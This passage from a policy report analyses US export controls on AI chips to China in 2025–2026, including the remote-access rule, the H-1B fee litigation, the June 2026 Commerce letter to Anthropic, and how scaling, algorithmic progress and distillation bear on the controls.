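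The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would buy fewer than 100,000 chips even at $25,000 each. Kessler's testimony covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, so nearly all of the stored chips would have had to arrive after mid-July. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales or the estimate was too high.

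On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether it would start again.

Chinese companies meanwhile bought weaker chips in bulk. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export limits, with a total list price of over $35 billion. If each card had a TPP just under 4,800, the order's combined TPP would be about the same as that of all the chips BIS approved. The cards would be less useful for training a large model, because the work would have to be divided among several times as many processors.

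### The remote-access rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad by controlling the chips that data centres buy. An exporter anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that AI chips will go to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP. Dividing that threshold by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips:

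12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

| Chip | Number that reaches 12 million TPP |
|---|---|
| A100 | 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 760 |
| MI325X | 570 |
| B200 | 330 |

The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 have a combined TPP of about 32 million, or 2.7 times the threshold. With 760 H200s running at a third of their top speed, the same training would take about five months instead of two. Training a model that needed 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights, would take almost 13 years on the same H200s. Under the threshold, Chinese companies can therefore rent enough computing power for research and smaller models, but not for training at the frontier.

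Data centres that share work over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H200s at each of several unconnected sites. That would work for inference, since each site can serve its own users, but it would be a poor way to train one large model. This fits the purpose BIS gave in the rule, which is to stop companies from using American chips "to train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

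"SI" stands for "super intelligence". The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed in September to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The stated purpose is much broader than the specific military and police uses of AI that BIS cited in October 2022.

The rule also applies if a data centre changes its customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are open to challenge. Enforcement depends on what exporters know, and a Chinese company can hide its ownership of a foreign customer.

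BIS added a general licence requirement for advanced chips sold to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would divert the chips. Sales to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian cloud company can.

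### Smuggling and China's own chips

Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. In 2025, CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He gave no number, but his admission matters because Nvidia has a commercial interest in playing the problem down.

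The largest known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that reportedly made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. The Commerce and Justice departments began investigating it in 2024, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and nobody has publicly established how many of its chips reached China. Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, said in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also described new software to detect smuggling, but said no company could stop smuggling alone.

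Prices suggest that smugglers do not come close to meeting demand. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with Blackwell chips. But a Chinese company with enough money could apparently still get chips that the United States had never approved for sale there.

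China's own production is also uncertain. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C processors in 2026. Each processor has a TPP of roughly 12,800, so meeting that plan would give China a total TPP of about 7.7 billion, just over half the total for the chips BIS approved in six months.

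Some of Huawei's supply came from outside China. CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon at the centre of a chip, for Huawei AI processors, ordered through front companies. Each Huawei 910C processor uses two of these dies. The November 2026 rule is meant to prevent a repeat. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI processors, and the rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer is not on BIS's approved lists.

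### Whether to sell

Huang argues that it is best for the United States if the world builds its AI systems on American technology. In April 2026 he said that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Sales pay for research on the next generation of chips. They may also keep Chinese developers writing software for Nvidia's products, which would leave Huawei with fewer customers and give the United States something it could withhold later. Khan made a similar argument in 2019.

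The tariff revenue is limited. A 25 percent tariff on Nvidia's best quarter of licensed sales, which brought in $2.4 billion, would raise $600 million.

A bigger problem with the dependence argument is that Beijing also understands it. In July 2026 The Information reported that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, and that they wanted companies to use those chips for training and Chinese processors for inference. Under that plan China would import American chips for the work its own chips do worst and reserve a large market for Huawei. The sales would add to China's computing power without making it much more dependent on the United States.

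Opponents of the sales care most about that added computing power. Amodei had defended the controls on the grounds that millions of chips would be hard to buy in secret, but the companies' requests to BIS, made openly, came to 3.4 million. Because the best chips are scarce, a chip that goes to China is often one that an American developer could have used. In 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority, but Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort against it with White House support, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

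The case against selling is stronger while Beijing controls imports this way. The H200's tripled price shows that Chinese companies were still very short of good chips in late 2026. If China could already make enough of them, American sales would mostly replace Chinese ones, and the case against selling would be weaker.

### Chips in the trade talks

Bessent's remark about the H20 is the clearest evidence that the administration was using chips to bargain. The H200 decision also followed a summit and trade negotiations, and the government took a share of the sales. Security concerns alone would not explain the timing or the payment.

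Yet the bargaining had limits. The licensed chips were still not reaching China in September 2026, four months after Trump and Xi met in Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. BIS announced the remote-access rule on 16 November, two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen for his third meeting with Xi that year. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also due to expire later that month, so an administration interested only in a trade deal would probably have waited to announce the rule.

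At the Shenzhen summit, Trump appeared to treat the most advanced chips separately from continued sales of weaker ones, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). That distinction best describes the policy as a whole. The administration treated older chips such as the H200 as something to trade, but still withheld Blackwell chips for security reasons. Officials set the boundary between the two and could move it in the next round of talks. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, before a deadline of 10 January for extending their trade truce.

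Domestic politics also influenced the November rule. Huang had resigned the week before, after news of his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials accuse the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang was back as chief executive by 3 December, when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee. At that hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said the main questions were how Nvidia had profited at the expense of national security and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The scandal makes it harder to tell whether the administration tightened the controls because of its own view of the risk or because of pressure from Congress.

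Congress was moving to take some of these decisions away from the president. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the bill would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling, and push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. McGuire said it would also ban Blackwell sales to China for 18 months and require Commerce to impose licences for remote access. Trump's administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule on its own, but a later administration could not do the same with licences that the law required.

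Neither chamber had voted on the final text by 9 December. If the bill becomes law that month, Trump could still offer China the H200 in trade talks, but he could not offer Blackwell chips until mid-2028.

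## Immigration and research funding after 2022

After Congress dropped the green-card exemption in 2022, presidents made policy on foreign researchers mostly through visa rules and proclamations. President Biden made it easier for AI researchers to come to the United States. From 2025 President Trump mostly made it harder, though by autumn 2026 federal judges had blocked his most expensive measure. Congress refused to cut research spending as deeply as Trump asked but did not raise it, and the White House directed more public science towards computing.

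### Biden's last measures

Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told agencies to speed up visas for people in the field. It also told the Labor Department to ask whether AI jobs belonged on Schedule A, a list of shortage occupations whose employers can skip a slow step in the green-card process. The Institute for Progress's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) found that the list had not changed since the 1990s and included nurses and physical therapists but no scientists or engineers. A trial that let H-1B workers renew their visas without leaving the country ended in April 2024.

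None of this added green cards. The Institute argued that the government could issue more than 300,000 unused green cards that Congress had authorised in past years, over two years' worth of the employment-based cap.

In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. In it, he called the lawful entry of noncitizens highly skilled in AI "a national security priority" and told agencies to use their existing powers to help. Talent was therefore still a priority in official strategy two years after the chip controls. But the memorandum created no visas. Less than three months later, BIS used its own powers to ration chips for most of the world. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

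### The H-1B fee

On 19 September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers living abroad. The administration said it wanted to protect American workers and prevent misuse of the visa. The fee would have been poorly targeted as a measure against China, because people born in India accounted for 71 percent of approved petitions in fiscal 2024 and people born in China for about 12 percent, according to IANS's *Second US judge blocks $100,000 H-1B fee* (2026).

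The fee was one of several changes, and they affect different people.

| Measure | Who bears it | Who escapes it | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 fee, September 2025 | Employers hiring from abroad, including universities | Employers of foreign graduates who change status inside the country | Blocked by two courts |
| Weighted lottery, December 2025 | Lower-paid applicants, including entry-level staff | Highly paid applicants | Final rule |
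| $103,265 fee, 2026 | Employers whose new hires count towards the annual cap | Universities and others outside the cap; renewals and changes of employer | Proposed |
| $100,000 fee for work after graduation | Foreign graduates of American universities, or their employers | Not settled | Under consideration |

A leading AI company could pay the $100,000 fee for a researcher it badly wanted, but a university often pays a postdoctoral researcher less than that in a year. After the government lost on appeal, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg described a proposed replacement that would spare universities but charge companies that hire foreign students straight from American doctoral programmes. Those students were the group the AI commission most wanted to keep.

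Courts have disagreed about whether the first fee is lawful. In December 2025 a judge in Washington upheld it under the president's power to restrict the entry of foreigners, and the US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities appealed. In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts sided with twenty states and held that the fee was a tax that Congress had never authorised. On 24 July an appeals court refused to restore the fee while the government's appeal went on (Barnes & Thornburg, *First Circuit Denies Government’s Request to Stay Decision*, 2026). The immigration service stopped collecting it four days later, having done so for about ten months.

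Trump nonetheless extended the fee in September. On 30 September Judge Haywood Gilliam in California blocked the agencies from enforcing either the original fee or the extension, because the agencies had skipped the public notice and comment that the law requires.

This litigation complicates the institutional explanation for the rise of chip controls. A president can act on skilled immigration as quickly as BIS can act on chips, at least to restrict it, but the legal basis is less certain. Congress gave the executive broad power over exports in 2018, but the appeals court doubted that immigration law lets the executive charge $100,000 for a visa petition.

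### Chinese students and the AI Action Plan

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. The party has about 100 million members, so officials could have read "connections" to cover a large share of Chinese families. Within weeks Trump offered Chinese students continued access as part of a trade understanding, and in August he said he would welcome 600,000 of them. He treated student visas much as he treated the H20 chip, first as a security risk and then as something to trade.

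An older and narrower restriction, from May 2020, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion. Biden kept it. CSET estimated in 2021 that it would exclude 3,000 to 5,000 people a year.

Chinese enrolment was falling before Rubio spoke. The Open Doors survey, an annual count of foreign students, recorded about 373,000 Chinese students in 2019–20 and 266,000 in 2024–25. The pandemic and better universities in China probably explain much of the drop, and the 2024–25 count came too early to show the effect of his announcement.

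The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends AI training for American workers, help for those who lose their jobs to AI, and apprenticeships for the electricians and technicians who build data centres. It also calls for tighter enforcement of chip controls. It makes no proposal to attract foreign researchers or to keep those who study in the United States, the policy that the commission had put first four years earlier. Trump's supporters had quarrelled in public over H-1B visas in December 2024, with technology executives in favour and opponents of immigration against, so the plan's drafters had an obvious reason to avoid the subject.

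### Espionage and the reply

The security case for tighter entry rules rests on real thefts. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while building a career with Chinese technology firms. Supporters of restrictions add that China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to help with state intelligence work. Visa checks cannot rule out that an honest researcher with family in China will come under pressure years later.

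But Ding joined Google in 2019 and, according to prosecutors, began copying files in 2022. Better controls inside the company would have been more likely to catch him than stricter visa screening. Refusing a researcher entry, unlike catching a thief, also sends their skills to another employer, perhaps a Chinese one. And a foreign laboratory can learn from an American model without anyone inside the company. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this.

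Some of the people most worried about China want more recruitment because of that worry. The Institute for Progress proposed that the Pentagon identify people worth hiring away from Chinese AI laboratories. The institute named the programme after Project Paperclip, which brought German scientists to America after the Second World War, and cited a call by the House committee on China for a talent strategy. Congress currently sets aside only 100 visas for researchers on certain Pentagon projects, and the department uses about 30 percent of them.

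The evidence supports tight control of access to the most sensitive material more than a general limit on who may enter the country. Officials could reasonably deny some people access to a frontier model's weights and still want them to work in California. The evidence on coercion is weaker, because governments publish few cases and successful operations leave no public record.

### Where leading researchers train and work

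MacroPolo, whose earlier count the commission had used, tracked researchers with papers at NeurIPS and treated roughly the top fifth of the field as "top-tier". It classified researchers' origin by where they earned their first degree.

| Share of top-tier AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
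| Working in China | 11% | 28% |

The American share of research jobs fell steeply as China produced many more researchers and the new ones increasingly stayed there. The share could therefore fall without researchers leaving the United States. In 2022, 38 percent of researchers at American institutions had first degrees from China and 37 percent had first degrees from the United States.

Most researchers who had already come to the United States stayed. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, even though those six years included a pandemic, criminal investigations of Chinese scientists and two rounds of chip controls. These researchers were already at the top of their field in 2019, and so were more likely than new students to have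 green cards and families in the country. Among computer scientists who finished American doctorates in 2017, 87 percent said they intended to stay, according to figures collected by the Institute for Progress. In a CSET survey of people with AI doctorates who had left the country, a third considered immigration limits highly relevant to their decision.

These figures suggest that researchers who came to the United States still tended to stay, but that a growing share of good researchers never came. DeepSeek's staff, largely trained in China, are one result. Making green cards easier to get would mainly affect researchers who do come, so it would slow China less now than it might have in 2019, though it would still help American companies.

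Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science in the US also fell, by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures reported by Business Standard. Over two years, enrolment fell by 18 percent in undergraduate programmes and 27 percent in graduate programmes. Press reports link the decline to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs. That seems likely for undergraduates, most of whom are American. Graduate programmes depend much more on foreign students, so visa policy may account for part of their larger fall, but the totals do not show how much each cause contributed.

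The commission had based its argument on a shortage of computer science graduates. By 2026, young people apparently saw too few entry-level jobs. A country can have both problems at once, because people who can improve a frontier model are much rarer than graduates who can write ordinary software, and AI had begun to do those graduates' work.

### Research money

Congress rejected a White House request to cut the 2026 budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF) by 57 percent. The request would have kept funding for AI research roughly level, at about $655 million, while cutting most other fields. AI's share of the agency's budget would therefore have more than doubled, to about a sixth.

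Researchers do not always receive the money Congress appropriates. In 2025 NSF cancelled more than 1,500 existing grants, and courts later restored some of them. It offered 1,500 of its main graduate fellowships that year, down from about 2,000 in 2024. Those fellowships go to citizens and permanent residents, so the cut reduced the supply of domestic scientists while the visa measures were discouraging foreign ones.

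The National AI Research Resource, the shared computing service the commission had proposed for academics, has survived on a small scale. A federal task force recommended in January 2023 that Congress spend $2.6 billion on it over six years. NSF instead opened a pilot in January 2024, with computing time and software contributed by other agencies and by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. The AI Action Plan backed the project, and in 2025 NSF offered up to $35 million over five years for a centre to run it. This money is more for coordination than for chips, so academics still depend on company donations.

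Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the administration's larger scientific project, by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform. Researchers would use it to train models on scientific data, and AI agents would propose experiments that robotic laboratories could run. The department had 270 days to demonstrate the platform on at least one problem, and the department aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

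The order came with no new appropriation. It mentions fellowships and training but relies mainly on machines and data, so it moved public research priorities in the same direction as export policy. Most of the researchers in CSET's 2022 survey would have prioritized people. However, they were describing their own projects, and a shared platform could give thousands of scientists equipment that no single grant would buy.

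### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

In 2022 BIS exempted foreign staff in the United States from its new chip controls. In 2026, however, the Commerce Department briefly applied its restrictions on an AI model to such staff.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Lutnick that required it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, in any country, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, its most capable public model. It planned to give Mythos 5, a version without some of the safeguards, to a limited group of organisations for cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it turned both models off for everyone.

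BIS calls this kind of order an "is informed" letter. It privately tells one company that a particular transaction now needs a licence, and takes effect without public comment. Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on 16 June. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models. The letter followed a warning from another American company, reportedly Amazon, that researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards.

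Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen exposed only minor software flaws, which were already known and could be found by other public models. It had a strong commercial interest in saying so, but the letter gave no technical details. Four members of Congress from both parties (2026) asked Lutnick what evaluations he had relied on and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities.

The legal basis was also doubtful. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner. Someone who uses Fable over the internet receives answers without seeing the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that did not treat remote use of software as an export. The bill then before Congress to regulate remote access also implied that BIS lacked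 the power to do so.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is unconvinced by the best answer Commerce could give, which is that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through its replies. Engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet under the rules, giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

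The argument is different for Anthropic's own staff because, as the essay accepts, researchers who handle the weights have the technology itself. The case for the order was therefore strongest for the people American AI companies most need to keep. Most people with AI doctorates in the United States were born abroad, and export law treats them as foreign until they become permanent residents. The longer they wait for a green card, the longer they risk being cut off from their work by a letter like this one.

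The government retreated in two steps. On 26 June a second letter let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on future releases. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A customer with staff in Canada had sued a week before the withdrawal, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

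McGuire explained why the earlier policy was different in an interview with Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*. He said the Biden administration had generally exempted controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rules because it worried about the effect on business in the United States. BIS had not explained the exemption in its 2022 rule. The AI Diffusion Rule had made the same exemption for model weights.

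The 2022 exemption also made the controls more precise, because they restricted China's purchases without restricting America's workforce. The 2026 letter put a Canadian engineer in San Francisco under the same ban as a military laboratory in Beijing. McGuire complained that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes let the chips they depend on reach China.

Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). The department withdrew the order without giving up its claim that access to a model can be an export, and other AI companies with foreign researchers have to plan for the possibility of a similar letter.

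## What the policy assumed about scaling and how it has held up

Between 2021 and 2026, American advisers and officials proposed or tried several ways to stay ahead in AI. Each could work only if AI improved in a particular way.

| Measure | What had to be true |
|---|---|
| The AI commission's plan, 2021 | The best researchers are scarce and will come to America if allowed |
| October 2022 controls | The best models need many fast chips with fast links between them |
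| October 2023 revision | A chip's arithmetic speed matters more than its links or memory |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Training compute is a fair guide to what a model can do |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | China can have older chips in limited numbers without catching up |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | A rented cluster is a danger mainly when it can train a large model |

The commission's plan depended least on scaling, since good researchers are useful whether progress comes from bigger training runs or better ideas. The chip measures depended on five assumptions. More compute would keep producing better models, and the best models would keep getting more expensive. Better algorithms would leave the advantage of owning more chips intact. Training would matter more than running a finished model, and a country short of chips would be unable to make up for the shortage with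 extra researchers.

### More compute and better models

Kaplan and colleagues guessed in 2020 that their scaling law would break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of training compute. DeepSeek used nearly four times that much to train V3 in 2024, and models have kept improving since.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) corrected the 2020 scaling law by showing that developers had been building models too large and training them on too little text. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat the company's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion, using the same training compute and about four times as much text. Compute was still the constraint, but how developers divided it between model size and training text mattered more than the 2020 results implied.

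The newest results show no stall in AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, beating the previous record of 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Scores have risen faster since late 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering.

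That is good evidence of progress but weaker evidence that compute caused it, because companies were also adding staff, data and better methods. The assumption has held up in a modest form. Every leading developer still needs a great deal of compute, but compute alone does not explain the recent pace of progress.

### Boiling the frog

McGuire used the phrase "boiling the frog" for the theory that chip controls hurt more each year. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that being six months behind would become a growing disadvantage as leading models needed more chips.

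Rising costs are not enough to produce this effect. China's supply of compute also has to grow more slowly than America's. If America's supply grows by a factor g each year and China's by a factor h, then:

ratio after t years = starting ratio × (g ÷ h)^t

Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. They also report that the new capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the table, US additions grow at that rate, and China's are shown at several different rates.

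| China's compute grows each year by a factor of | American lead after three years |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32 to 1 |
| 2 | 14 to 1 |
| 2.5 | 7 to 1 |
| 3.5 | 2.5 to 1 |

In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, recorded in autumn 2025, McGuire argued that China was heading for the top of this table. He compared Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans. Nvidia's best chip was then about four times as powerful as Huawei's, and the plans implied that it would be 26 times as powerful by the third quarter of 2027. If Nvidia made seven or eight million of its best chips that year, Huawei would need about 200 million to match them. McGuire estimated that this would take 11 million silicon wafers, while TSMC's entire output was about 17 million a year. He called his assumptions generous to Huawei, although he assumed that only 30 percent of the chips it made would work.

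He assumed that connecting many weak chips loses no performance, an assumption that favours China. But he also assumed that both companies would make only their best chips, and he compared total production rather than what each country's developers could buy. His forecast leaves out smuggled, rented and licensed American chips. The world's supply of computing power is also growing more slowly than in 2023, when it grew about sixfold.

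The theory also depends on Washington keeping the limit fixed. In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider exports to China of the H200, whose processing score is more than three times the level at which the 2022 and 2023 rules began to require a licence. McGuire had already complained to ChinaTalk that officials were moving from a fixed limit, which let the American lead grow over time, to allowing sales of chips that were only slightly better than China's best. McGuire said this gave companies a reason to exaggerate how good Huawei's chips were.

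The prediction that the hardware gap will widen is plausible where the United States keeps its limits in place. Whether Chinese models fall behind along with Chinese chips depends on how much developers can do with the chips they have.

### Algorithms that need less compute

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by tracking how much compute the best methods of each year need to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition. Ho and colleagues did it for text in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), using more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly five to fourteen months.

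If h is the halving time in months, then after t months:

compute needed = compute needed at the start × 2^(−t/h)

Take a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. With a halving time of eight months it needs the following:

| Months later | Operations needed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 16 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 24 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |
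| 32 | 6 × 10²⁴ |

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and no way to get more would reach today's frontier in about 27 months. Across Ho and colleagues' range, it would take between 17 and 47 months.

Chip controls can therefore delay a particular dangerous capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, but cannot withhold it for good. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

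A lead over a rival is different, because the leader can use the better algorithms too. Suppose both sides adopt the same methods, and the training compute of each grows 2.5-fold a year. An eight-month halving time multiplies the value of that compute by another 2.8 a year, so effective compute grows sevenfold. The follower's lag is then:

lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

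A sevenfold disadvantage in compute then means a lag of one year, and the lag stays at a year as long as the ratio doesn't change. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the lag, but the leader's effective compute remains the same multiple of the follower's.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found reason to doubt that the follower gains as much from new methods as the leader. They started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed important inventions from small models one at a time to measure how much each contributed. Those inventions accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others described in the literature for less than another tenfold.

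They then trained models of different sizes and found that most of the missing gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grew with compute. With this included, they could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold.

For example, if a hypothetical method halves the cost of a small training run and its advantage grows with the fourth root of compute, it would cut the cost of a run 10,000 times larger by a factor of 20. A laboratory with few chips would get little from the method and might not discover that it works. Chips and algorithms would then each make the other more valuable.

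The finding helps the case for controls, but it depends heavily on the transformer, a design introduced in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues found little such effect for many other inventions. Chinese companies also train models far larger than those in the experiments, so they already get most of the transformer's benefit. Having more compute is still an advantage, but efficiency gains have turned it into a lead in time, which a follower can shorten by other means.

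### Reasoning, reinforcement learning and distillation

In 2022, BIS aimed its export controls at the clusters that train large models. Since late 2024, developers have made much of their progress with methods that use chips differently.

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and often does better if it writes more of them. That moves cost from training to inference. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so an answer of 10,000 tokens from a model like DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters, takes:

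2 × 37 billion × 10,000 ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁴ operations

Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, as many as it takes to produce 4.5 billion such answers. A company that served 100 million of them a day would perform that many operations in about six weeks.

Total processing performance is a poor guide to how well a chip handles inference, as the H20 had shown by combining a low score with fast memory. Bogaart and colleagues note that inference can improve much more than a chip's raw speed suggests, and Epoch AI has built a separate index to measure these gains. BIS included memory speed in its January 2026 limits, but the remote-access rule is still based only on processing performance.

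Inference still takes chips, and a popular model takes many. A shortage limits how many customers a Chinese company can serve and how many AI agents it can run at once, and it may also limit the company's income. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run contest between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue brings further investment.

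Chinese companies have responded with cheap models. The British government's AI Security Institute tested models on simulated cyberattacks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in summer 2026. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. These list prices may not cover the companies' costs, and V4-Pro did not get as far in the attack as Opus did. Even so, the prices suggest that the shortage of computing power is not severe enough to keep Chinese companies from offering their models widely.

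Reinforcement learning, the method DeepSeek used for R1, also makes progress less dependent on giant training clusters. Most of the computation goes into generating answers for a program to score, and separate groups of chips can do that while communicating less often than ordinary training requires. Z.ai said of GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, that "every gain comes from post-training" on the base model already used for GLM-5.2, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot similarly made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026).

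Someone had to train the base models first, though, and Kimi's has about three trillion parameters. A limit on large clusters makes new base models harder to build but does much less to stop a company from improving one it already has.

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, is the most awkward case for chip controls. Suppose a developer collects a million answers of 10,000 tokens each. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters on them takes:

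6 × 37 billion × 10 billion ≈ 2.2 × 10²¹ operations

That is less than a thousandth of the compute used to train V3. DeepSeek's paper on R1 compares two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series, one improved with large-scale reinforcement learning and the other trained on R1's answers. On AIME, the mathematics competition, the first copy got 47 percent right and the second about 73 percent. For a small model, training on a stronger model's answers took less compute and produced better results than reinforcement learning.

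Export licences for chips do not prevent distillation. American companies can try to detect it by checking accounts, or make it harder by limiting use and hiding the model's reasoning. Because a follower can copy only what the leader has released, distillation helps Chinese companies stay close behind more than it helps them get ahead.

The emphasis on training has held up worst of the assumptions behind the 2022 rule. The controls now restrict how much AI China can run at least as much as how good a model it can build. The amount of AI a country can run may matter a great deal to its economy or army, but BIS did not design the 2022 limits around it.

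### When compute supplies research labour

Much of the argument over talent and chips depends on how easily one can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is well above 1, a laboratory short of compute can make up for it by hiring, but if it is near zero, hiring would help little because the extra researchers would lack the compute to run experiments.

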